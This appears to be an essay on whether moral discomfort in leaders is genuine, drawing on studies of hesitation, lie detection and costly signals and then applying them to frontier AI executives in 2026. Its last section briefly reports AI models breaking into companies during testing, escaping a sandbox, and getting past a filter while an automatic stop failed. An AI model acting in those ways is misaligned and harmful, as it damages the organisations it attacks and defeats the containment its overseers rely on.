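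People occasionally notice the change in themselves. Dan, a decorated major and one of the veterans in *Soldiers' Talk*, said he had felt himself losing "respect for people's lives". Moment reports that two weeks after the capture of Gaza, he and another officer were stuck in traffic behind a cart, and the other officer remarked on how strange it was to have to stop for a human being and not be allowed to kill him. Dan could compare his state of mind with how he had felt before a very short war, but a minister whose feelings fade over ten years has no such contrast to alert her.

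Gradual loss of reluctance could remove most of the benefit of choosing a reluctant person. Suppose the reluctant politician in the earlier example considers 100 proposals every year. In her first year, a second look stops 6 of the 9 unnecessary acts she was about to do. If the second look becomes a fifth less effective each year, it will stop between 2 and 3 in her fifth year and fewer than 1 in her tenth. Over the decade it will prevent about 27 unnecessary acts instead of 60, most of them in the first four years. On these invented numbers, voters who chose her for her reluctance would have good reason to limit how long she stayed in office.

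### Three questions about anyone's reluctance

These failures suggest what to ask about a person who says, or seems, to find a wrong hard:

- Does the reluctance concern the victim, or the reluctant person?
- Has it ever stopped an act?
- Does it survive repetition?

A person's words don't always show whom the reluctance concerns. The two peasant boys wrote about their own consciences, yet they died rather than do what the SS did to others. The person's actions toward the victim are better evidence. If the minister is troubled about her colleague, she will be able to say what she owes him and will probably have tried to make it up to him, whereas if she is troubled mainly about herself, reassurance from her friends may be enough to ease her mind.

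It is harder to deceive oneself about whether reluctance has ever stopped an act, but this takes time to learn. In the first-year example, the politician reconsiders 18 acts and drops 7 of them. A similar politician who had reconsidered only 5 acts would still have about a 1 in 12 chance of having dropped none, so a new minister who has refused nothing may have had too few occasions. The chance of dropping none of 18 acts is about 1 in 7,000, so by then it is hard to believe that her reluctance does anything. Her refusals must also have meant giving up something she wanted, because a minister who decides against a lie when she expects a newspaper to find out has shown prudence rather than moral reluctance.

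Reluctance that has lasted for years isn't reassuring by itself, since Himmler's stomach trouble may have lasted too. The reluctance must still affect decisions. A minister's longtime colleagues can judge this better than she can, for instance by recalling whether she still asks for alternatives, as she did when she first took office.

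## Can moral discomfort be performed, and can observers tell?

A minister's colleagues could tell voters whether she still asks for alternatives, but voters seldom know them, so they mostly rely on what she says and how she looks when she says it. Anyone can say that a decision was agonising, and how much a politician gains by saying so depends on how people judge someone who seems to have found it hard.

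### How people judge those who hesitate

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In some versions of the story, Robert could spend $1,000,000 either on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In others, he had to choose whether Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old would get the only available liver. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. The researchers combined participants' answers into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

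| What Robert does | Outrage if he decides quickly and easily | Outrage if he decides slowly and with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Hesitation made Robert look worse when he was weighing a child's life against money, and better when he was weighing it against another child's life. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people treat a life as sacred and think it wrong even to consider putting a price on it, so the longer Robert considers it, the worse he seems. When he must choose between two children, deliberating for a long time shows that he takes both lives seriously.

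This gives people in power a reason to present their choices as tragic. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who are outraged when someone trades a sacred value for money often accept the trade once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert could say that the new equipment would save other children, and that he had hardly slept for a week. Both statements might be true, but he would have a reason to make them even if they weren't.

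Later experiments suggest that hesitation may help Robert even when he openly chooses the money. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, gave 181 students the original wording of the version in which he lets Johnny die. On a nine-point scale of willingness to punish him, the quick Robert scored 4.15 and the slow one 3.39, the reverse of what Tetlock and colleagues had found. A second version, in which participants compared two hospital directors, also favoured the slow one. Critcher and colleagues think the original result was an anomaly. In the original study, the difference in outrage between the two Roberts who kept the money, 5.14 against 5.71, wasn't statistically significant, although participants were significantly keener to punish the slow one. Both teams agree that a director who saves Johnny looks better if he does it at once.

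Critcher and colleagues found the same pattern in two other stories. In one, Justin and Nate each find a wallet full of cash in a car park, and Justin decides quickly what to do while Nate deliberates. Participants thought Justin had the worse character when both men kept the money, and the better character when both handed it in. In the other, a wealthy employer offers to triple a struggling mother's salary if she lets him adopt her son, though she suspects his motives. Participants judged her more harshly for accepting after three seconds than after three days. They seemed to reason that someone who decides quickly is certain, and so has few motives to do otherwise.

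Much like Williams, observers take hesitation before a wrong as a sign that something in the person resisted it, and they think better of her for it. They may be mistaken. Critcher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what the speed of a decision shows. The housing minister might take three days to decide on a lie because she was working out whether a newspaper would discover it, or she might refuse to lie immediately because she had faced the same question many times before.

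The experiments also suggest that people who commit a wrong have more to gain from showing discomfort than people who refuse. A minister who misleads her colleague looks better if people think she struggled with the decision, while one who refuses looks best if she says she never considered it. We should therefore expect to hear about painful decisions mostly from people who went ahead. Walzer thought that a mere politician would pretend to have clean hands, but once the public knows what he did, he may do better to express regret.

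### Does hesitation earn trust?

People may judge someone more favorably without trusting her with anything. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested both. Participants learned how another person had answered a dilemma in which the only way to save five workers from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then decided how much money to send that person in a trust game like the ones in the guilt-proneness studies. In a version with real money, they sent 59% of their money to someone who refused to sacrifice the stranger and 40% to someone who accepted the sacrifice.

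People's liking for those who agree with them doesn't fully explain the preference. Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves showed no consistent preference for either partner, and in one study they expected more money back from the one who refused to push. Bostyn and Roets confirmed the main finding in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

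In another experiment, Everett and colleagues told 292 participants that the other person had found the decision either "very difficult" or "very easy". Participants rated people who accepted the sacrifice as noticeably more moral if they had found the decision difficult. A randomly chosen participant who had read about a difficult decision would give a higher rating than one who had read about an easy decision about 65% of the time. But the difference in trustworthiness ratings was smaller and not statistically significant, and difficulty made no detectable difference to how much money participants sent.

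Pizarro, one of the researchers, said in a university press release on Newswise that participants viewed people who accepted the sacrifice too easily "a bit more suspiciously". The moral ratings support this, but the suspicion didn't show in what participants did with their money. Everett and colleagues aren't sure whether the two measures diverge or the money was just a noisier measure. Only 137 of the participants judged someone who had accepted the sacrifice, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

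If the difference is real, it may be because participants were thinking about what the other person would do to them. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman raises with Crockett the worry that someone who judges by consequences might, under some circumstances, decide to break the rule in dealing with you. Someone who hates sacrificing the stranger but does it anyway might also sacrifice her partner in the game, however much she hated it. On Williams's view she would do so less often than someone who felt nothing, but a participant who meets her once in a game for small sums may not care about that.

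According to the same press release, when participants learned that the person at risk had expressed a desire to live or a willingness to die, they favoured people who respected that wish, even if that meant killing. This suggests that they value regard for the victim more than squeamishness about killing, a distinction Williams's criterion depends on.

### Can observers spot a fake?

People could safely reward discomfort if they could tell when it was real, but they are generally poor at telling lies from truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to spot lies in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

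Suppose that half of the politicians who say they are troubled are lying, and that voters are as accurate as these judges. When voters believe a politician, the chance that she is telling the truth is 61 in 114, or about 54%. When they disbelieve her, the chance that she is lying is about 55%. Both figures are only slightly above the 50% that voters could assume without watching her. Professional experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers, court judges and psychologists are no better at detecting lies than students.

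In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people miss lies mainly because liars give off few useful signs. They found this to be a bigger problem than people looking for the wrong signs, such as a lack of eye contact, which people everywhere associate with lying, according to the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018). If Hartwig and Bond are right, teaching voters to read faces wouldn't help much. They also found that people tend to suspect speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent. This could count against a reluctant minister who is really torn about what she has done, because she is likely to sound ambivalent.

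Some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. Elections probably favour candidates who seem credible, so successful politicians may be harder to read than the people in these studies, and voters who feel sure they can see a leader's pain may be seeing only an expressive face.

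Faked remorse may have its own signs, though most research on lie detection isn't about moral feeling. UBC Okanagan describes a 2012 study led by Leanne ten Brinke in which 31 Canadian undergraduates talked on video about a real wrong they had done, with either genuine or fabricated remorse. Her team coded the emotions in the students' faces across nearly 300,000 frames. Students faking remorse showed a wider range of emotions, and their negative expressions more often led straight to another emotion instead of back to a neutral face.

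The study's set-up resembles a politician's position because the wrong was real and only the remorse was in doubt. But all the frames came from 31 people, none of them professional public speakers, and the patterns emerged from coding video frame by frame, whereas a voter watching an interview sees each expression once, for a fraction of a second. An adviser who knew about the study could also tell the minister to keep her face still.

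Courts have to make the same judgment about defendants, who have an obvious reason to seem sorry. The legal scholar Susan Bandes, in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), argues that there is no evidence anyone can assess remorse accurately in a courtroom, although remorse can affect sentences. She worries that judges and jurors find it harder to recognise remorse in defendants of another race. She also thinks that courts often confuse remorse with shame, and finds little evidence that it predicts whether an offender will obey the law afterwards. So even a judge who could always spot fake remorse wouldn't necessarily know which offenders were safe to release.

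### Half-sincere discomfort

Research on lie detection sorts speakers into liars and truth-tellers, but a politician who describes her anguish may not quite be either. Williams discusses something close to this in "Truth, Politics, and Self-Deception", a chapter of *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He distinguishes two virtues, sincerity and accuracy. A sincere person says what she believes, and an accurate one takes care that what she believes is true. The main threat to accuracy is wishful thinking.

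Suppose a housing minister tells an interviewer that she hates misleading people, and she believes it. But she would like to be someone who hates it, and she has never asked herself how often she misleads people or whether her dislike has ever stopped her. Viewers who look for signs of lying won't find any, because she isn't lying. She may feel slight unease but describe it as strong, and after describing it several times, she may remember it as strong.

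Williams thinks that philosophers writing about self-deception focus too much on the self as deceiver. When there are liars about, careful listening is at least as important as blaming the liars, and he thinks the same applies within one person. On this view, the minister's main fault is believing flattering things about herself too readily. Her audience may share this fault, since people who voted for her would also like to think she has a conscience.

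The media make moral discomfort easier to perform. Williams says that they present leading politicians like characters in a soap opera "being played by people of the same name", with broadly sketched personalities and regular triumphs and humiliations. Viewers accept "the invitation to half believe in them", as they do with characters in a real soap opera. A troubled conscience can then become part of a politician's character, like a quick temper, and viewers can find it moving without asking whether it affects what the politician does.

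Williams calls this collective self-deception. Politicians, the media and the audience all pretend that the actual world is being dealt with responsibly, when very little of it is. A long interview about how heavily a decision weighed on the minister can contribute to the pretence if nobody asks her whether the decision was necessary. Even if she answers every question sincerely, the public will learn nothing more about the colleague she misled.

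Asking politicians more questions about their feelings could lead more of them to fake discomfort. Williams quotes the adage that people who ask no questions get told no lies, and infers that the number of lies a government tells depends partly on how hard people press it for answers. He is writing about official secrets, but if interviewers expect every minister to say how she felt, those who felt nothing will have to lie or look callous, and most will express some discomfort. The culture of contrition that Tillyris complains about would then lead ministers to express more contrition without making them more reluctant to do wrong.

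Williams also says that a method of forming beliefs is useless if it produces a belief whether or not the belief is true. Judging sincerity by watching someone speak is nearly useless by this standard, since strangers believe 61% of truth-tellers and 53% of liars. Voters need to look for something that reluctant people do much more often than others.

### Why costly signals are more credible

A costly signal is an act that shows a trait because people without the trait would seldom find the act worth doing. The economist Robert Frank applied this idea to moral emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that a tendency to feel guilty can benefit the person who has it. Many profitable ventures need a partner who won't cheat even when nobody could catch her. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating suits such ventures, so she will get more offers than a rival who would feel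 no guilt, provided other people can recognise what she is like.

Frank thought that people can recognise moral discomfort partly because emotional expressions, such as blushing, are hard to produce at will. Studies of lie detection cast doubt on how well this works among strangers. His argument holds up better if people learn about each other from what they have given up.

Frank also explains why fakers never disappear entirely. If you would lose 50 by trusting a faker and use up 5 by investigating someone properly, investigating is worthwhile only when more than one person in ten is a faker. When nearly everyone is sincere, nobody checks, so fakers do well until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile again. A public that has met mostly honest politicians is therefore easy to fool.

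In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), the philosophers Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor use evolutionary models to study how guilt and apology could spread in a population. The players interact repeatedly, sometimes wrong a partner by mistake, and can apologise. Some players feel guilty and go back to cooperating, while others offer fake apologies and go on cheating. Guilt can help a player in these models by making her apologies more believable or by making her give something up to apologise.

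Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a partner accepts an apology, a sincere person gains 20 from years of cooperation, while a faker gains 5 by cheating once more before the partner notices. If each loses 3 by apologising, both still gain overall, so the partner can't tell them apart. If each loses 8, only the sincere person gains overall, so the partner can safely believe her apology. If each would lose 25, nobody apologises and the cooperation ends. Both people lose the same amount by apologising, so the loss separates them only because the sincere person has more to gain.

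Sometimes acting reluctant is harder for people who don't feel reluctance. Any minister who refuses to tell a useful lie gives up whatever the lie would have brought her. A reluctant minister at least avoids the unease of having told it, while an untroubled one would have felt none. Refusing is therefore easier for the reluctant minister, which is why refusals are better evidence of reluctance than interviews are.

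Someone who felt no discomfort could easily say "this was the hardest decision of my life," so the remark will impress only people who haven't considered that. A specific admission that could harm the speaker is far more credible than a general remark about the burdens of office. If the minister told the newspaper that she had promised the job to her colleague and then misled him until the vote, her opponents could use it against her and she might lose her own post. Finding the colleague another good job would also be far more credible than a general remark, if she could have used that job to win someone else's support.

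The more fakers stand to gain, the larger the sacrifice needed to deter them. In the example, an apology that meant a loss of 8 deterred a faker who would gain only 5. If being trusted would make him prime minister, which he values at 100, he will gladly accept that loss. Giving up a minor post is therefore weak evidence about someone who hopes to win a major one by doing so. A sacrifice is stronger evidence if the person made it before she had much to gain, or expected nobody to hear about it. A secret sacrifice can't win her any trust at the time, but if a colleague reveals it ten years later, it will be some of the best evidence available.

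### How much words and sacrifices should change an observer's mind

An invented example compares what politicians say with what they give up. Suppose that half of 1,000 politicians are reluctant in Williams's sense. Of these, 80% say publicly that they are uneasy about the disagreeable things they do, as do 60% of the others. But only 20% of the reluctant politicians have sacrificed something important to avoid committing a wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

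| What an observer learns | Reluctant politicians | Others | Chance that the politician is reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| She voices unease | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| She voices none | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| She has made a costly sacrifice | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| She has made none | 400 | 490 | 45% |

The observer starts with a 50% chance that a given politician is reluctant. Hearing her voice unease raises it only to 57%, because many politicians who aren't reluctant would voice it too. Silence has a larger effect, lowering the chance from 50% to 33%, because most politicians voice unease. Learning that she made a sacrifice raises the chance to 91%, because a reluctant politician is ten times as likely to have made one. Learning that she hasn't made one lowers it only to 45%, since most reluctant politicians haven't either.

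A politician can therefore harm herself by keeping quiet, even though speaking gains her little. This gives politicians who feel no unease a strong reason to learn to express it. If 80% of them voice unease too, observers will learn nothing from either speech or silence. Silence would also be weaker evidence that a politician is untroubled if many reluctant politicians shared Williams's dislike of public displays of remorse and kept their feelings to themselves.

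Observers will most often meet a politician who voices unease but, as far as they know, has never given anything up. If speaking and sacrificing are independent within each group, the chance that she is reluctant is about 52%. This is close to the observer's initial estimate, because her words and her lack of sacrifices point in opposite directions and nearly cancel out.

The more occasions someone has had to make a sacrifice, the more informative it is that she has made none. Suppose the figures of 20% and 2% apply to each occasion independently. If a politician has had five occasions and made no sacrifice, the chance that she is reluctant falls from 50% to about 27%. This is a reason to ask what someone has had the opportunity to refuse, as well as what she has refused.

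These results depend on how common reluctance is to begin with. If only one politician in ten is reluctant, hearing a politician voice unease raises the chance that they are reluctant from 10% to about 13%, and learning about a sacrifice raises it to about 53%. Someone who thinks politics drives out reluctant people, or wears their reluctance away, should therefore ask for more than one sacrifice before trusting a long-serving minister.

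The result also depends on the 2% figure for the others, which would rise if sacrifices became a recognised route to power. If 10% of the others made one, a sacrifice would raise the chance from 50% to only 67%. Some of them would be calculating, but some might act from pride, stubbornness or loyalty to a cause. Sartre's Hugo would probably give up a great deal to keep his party from negotiating with its enemies. A sacrifice shows that a person cared about something more than what she gave up, but observers still have to find out whether that something was the people she would otherwise have wronged.

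## Do the leaders of frontier AI companies meet the criterion?

The leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI systems, often say that their work troubles them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a television interview that he was uncomfortable. In November Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more. By then both companies had delayed or paused some of their work, and both said this had been costly. How much we can learn about the two men from this depends partly on whether a test for politicians suits people who run companies.

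### Does the test transfer?

Williams says that the acts he has in mind are "in no way confined to politics" and come to seem necessary wherever people bargain over large interests without fixed rules. He says the public condemns them more in politics because people expect ruthlessness from those who openly pursue their own interests, but not from those with "larger moral pretensions". Frontier AI companies have such pretensions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit. A company that describes itself this way has little reason to object if people judge it as they would judge a government.

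Williams's warning about large stakes also applies to AI. Suppose a leader believes that advanced AI will eventually save 20 million lives a year. Bringing that forward by six weeks would save about 2.3 million people, so a hasty decision with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing that would save about 2,300 lives in expectation. But if haste also adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, it would cause about 8,000 deaths in expectation. Nobody can measure either probability, so arithmetic alone won't stop a leader who wants to go ahead. He can easily settle on figures that favour doing so.

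In other ways, AI leaders are unlike Williams's politicians. Politicians also choose their careers, but founding Anthropic was optional in a way that governing a country is not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". People who think he answered it wrongly will say that founding the company was the first unnecessary wrong, and that its later acts seem necessary only because of that first wrong.

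People also disagree about whether the later acts are necessary, whereas nobody doubted that the housing minister needed six more votes. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and it is possible to build it safely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, accused them in September of "gambling with our lives" (The Business Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). If Coxon is right, these leaders rarely need to do wrong, and they are uneasy about wrongs they could stop committing.

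The companies also help create the necessity they cite as their justification. The small party would have wanted its junior post whatever the minister had done before, but each AI company hurries partly because the others do. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks it lets Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because rivals are induced to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which he still considers woefully inadequate. Unlike the minister, a reluctant AI leader therefore has to ask whether his haste will force a rival to hurry, and so force him to hurry again.

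Everyone is at risk. Most people never went into the AI business, so Truman's kitchen-heat principle doesn't cover them, and they can't vote a chief executive out. Most are also strangers to him. In the trust-game experiments, guilt-prone people were more generous than others only towards a partner who had risked everything on them. A leader with a strong conscience might feel responsible for his staff, customers and investors, who knowingly rely on him, but much less responsible for eight billion people who have never met him.

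Finally, AI leaders make few very large decisions. The politician in the earlier example dropped 7 of the 18 acts she reconsidered. An equally reluctant AI leader who reconsidered only three launches would have a nearly 1 in 4 chance of stopping none of them, so outsiders would learn little from his record. AI leaders also make many smaller decisions, such as how long to test a model, what to tell a regulator or whether to keep an inconvenient promise. These are closer to Williams's examples, but outsiders seldom hear about them.

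The argument from habit still holds. It applies to anyone who receives many tempting proposals and cannot reliably tell which are necessary, and AI leaders seem to fit that description at least as well as ministers do.

### Which of their acts wrong somebody?

The largest act at issue is putting people at risk without their consent. This doesn't always wrong them. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day, but one careful driver adds very little risk, nearly everybody benefits from roads, and elected governments make the rules. It is harder to excuse a few companies for risking everyone's lives. Amodei rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully they build. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he put the probability of something bad happening at "very low" if developers build AI in the right way and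 "very high" if they don't.

That is a good reason for building carefully, but it isn't an answer to people who would rather he didn't build at all. By Williams's test, a leader sees the moral cost if he admits that those people have a just complaint even when his reasons are good. Amodei comes close to admitting this in his September essay, where he says society must have a say in how people use the technology.

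Other acts are closer to Williams's list of lies, broken promises and concealment. A company might release a model with too little testing because a rival is about to release one, abandon a public commitment once it becomes expensive, or keep quiet about a failure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied for too long about the technology having risks.

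Google's break-in was one of several. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its model Claude had broken into three organisations. These aren't cases of dirty hands, because nobody at the companies ordered the attacks. The victims can still justly complain that people there decided to run the tests with the safeguards then in place.

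If better safeguards would have prevented the break-ins, they were unnecessary wrongs, and they happened at companies whose leaders had talked about the dangers of AI for years. This counts only slightly against those leaders, since someone can worry a great deal about a danger and still contain it badly. OpenAI has admitted that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

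### What are the leaders uneasy about?

When CBS News asked Amodei how much personal responsibility he felt, he said "I'm uncomfortable." He had just said that it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he agreed with people who ask why the government isn't. So his discomfort was about who holds the power, not about anything he had done with it. This is closer to Plato's reluctance to rule than to Williams's reluctance to wrong people.

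Even as reluctance to rule, it has limits. When asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He worries that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He then qualified his answer, saying that he didn't know about handing it over but favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance. His worry is reasonable, but no such combination of governments exists, so his answer commits him to nothing at present. He also called the speed of progress a warning sign that "we need to slow down", but said this did not mean that Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models.

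Williams wants leaders who must overcome a reluctance to go ahead, but Altman describes overcoming a reluctance to hold back. On 30 November he proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. He wrote that this is "not a natural position for me to be excited about", because he loves technological acceleration (full post in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In Aristotle's terms, he sounds self-controlled rather than virtuous. Self-control still has some value, since employees with more of it commit less misconduct.

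Altman has come closer to self-criticism elsewhere. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. He ran OpenAI for nearly all of that time. But he was talking about the world and a whole industry, and someone can say that everybody was careless without saying what he did wrong himself.

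Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has voiced less unease about the pace of AI. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but also said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). These positions are compatible, since he may think that each company can decide for itself when to wait. His reticence shouldn't count for much against him, because a leader who delays a model without saying how hard it was may be as reluctant as one who writes essays about it.

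### What did their companies do?

Anthropic made its earliest sacrifice before it had a product. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

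On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. It committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. The limits on the pace of development, however, depended on cooperation across the industry (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Amodei didn't break his word, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. But his call for a slowdown had not yet changed how often his company released models.

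By 30 November Anthropic had gone further. It put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

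OpenAI's pauses began in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In early September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, although *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) had just called it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

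On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was still in training, got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic stop failed. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement-learning training and internal use of models for 11 days. At the end of the month, it shelved the next version of its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names that model as one the company has held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

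The table sets these events beside what the leaders and their companies said.

| Who and when | What they said | What they did | What it cost them | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before ChatGPT | It was unsure how safe Claude was and did not want to start a race | Held Claude back for about six months | Perhaps an early lead in the market | The product may not have been ready |
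| Anthropic, February 2026 | It had pledged to pause without adequate safeguards | Dropped the pledge | Some trust, though it avoided the risk of having to pause | A belief that pausing alone would help less careful rivals |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | "I'm uncomfortable"; the industry must slow down | Committed to outside evaluators and launched Opus 5.5 | Some secrecy, but no sales | Reassuring staff, regulators and investors |
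| Anthropic, November 2026 | It would hold itself to a higher standard of safety | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and paused general releases | Part of its lead and some revenue | Protecting its own secrets; answering its critics |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Altman told staff that it might slow down, perhaps with rivals | Paused some training, then released GPT-6 Astra | Training time | The Hugging Face attack; a shortage of computing power |
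| OpenAI, late September 2026 | The pause had a "real competitive cost" | Paused most work on its most capable models for 11 days | Eleven days of that work | A model had just got past its safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Shelved the release | Sales of a new flagship | The model might have harmed customers |
| Meta, 2026 | Zuckerberg doubted the need for an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed a Muse model | Time on the market | A Muse model had broken into another company during testing |

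### Is the fear marketing?

Some critics think the leaders voice fear because they profit from it. One version of the charge is that calling a product dangerously powerful advertises it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential paperwork for an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raises the same question about timing, and notes that Elon Musk, whose company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, had endorsed Amodei's call. Quartz remarks that an essay Amodei published in January "also reads as a positioning statement".

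Another version is that the companies want regulation that would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, made this charge against the November essay, in which Amodei proposes that government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models and be able to block them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argues that such regulation will let companies that can afford many lawyers write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to curb China's progress through "regulatory monopolies".

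One reply is that Amodei seems sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects the charge that he stokes fear to protect his market position, writing "I don't buy it." The blogger thinks Amodei feels a real obligation to describe what is coming and takes opposing arguments seriously. This may be right, but people are poor at judging sincerity from how someone talks, and there is little reason to think they do better with essays.

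A better reply is that Amodei began working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so he can't have been advertising its products. This makes it unlikely that he invented the fear for investors, but it doesn't rule out that he keeps voicing it partly because it has become useful.

The details of his proposals also fit badly with the charge that he is seeking favourable rules. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that American states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits. Le Pogam's worry about newcomers still applies, because even a well-meant system of licensed tests could be easier for a rich company to pass. But a sincerely frightened person can propose a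 bad policy, so this flaw would not show that he is insincere.

The stock market's reaction gave the critics some support. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a gain of more than $150 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. A six-week delay that comes with such a gain doesn't look like much of a sacrifice. However, Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had been circulating all weekend, so investors may have been reacting to those instead. What a sacrifice reveals about a leader also depends on what he expected to lose. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, and Amodei would have needed some confidence to predict that news of a delay would lift them.

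OpenAI faces a similar charge. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that while Altman was discussing a slowdown with his staff, demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve its customers gives up less by slowing down. The shortage may help explain the talk of a slowdown in early September, but not the pause later that month, which followed a breach.

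Critics have also attacked the limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November. Downes's (2026) short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, which has the same title as OpenAI's statement, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports the more specific objection that the proposal doesn't state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke it. Another objection is that the proposal relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI has at least accepted some competitive disadvantage by promising to publish those figures, which competitors could use.

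OpenAI published this statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. Williams worried that making politicians answer to the public instantly would lead to hypocrisy and "competition in pre-emptive press releases". Whatever prompted the timing, leaders who see a rival praised for caution have a reason to sound cautious too.

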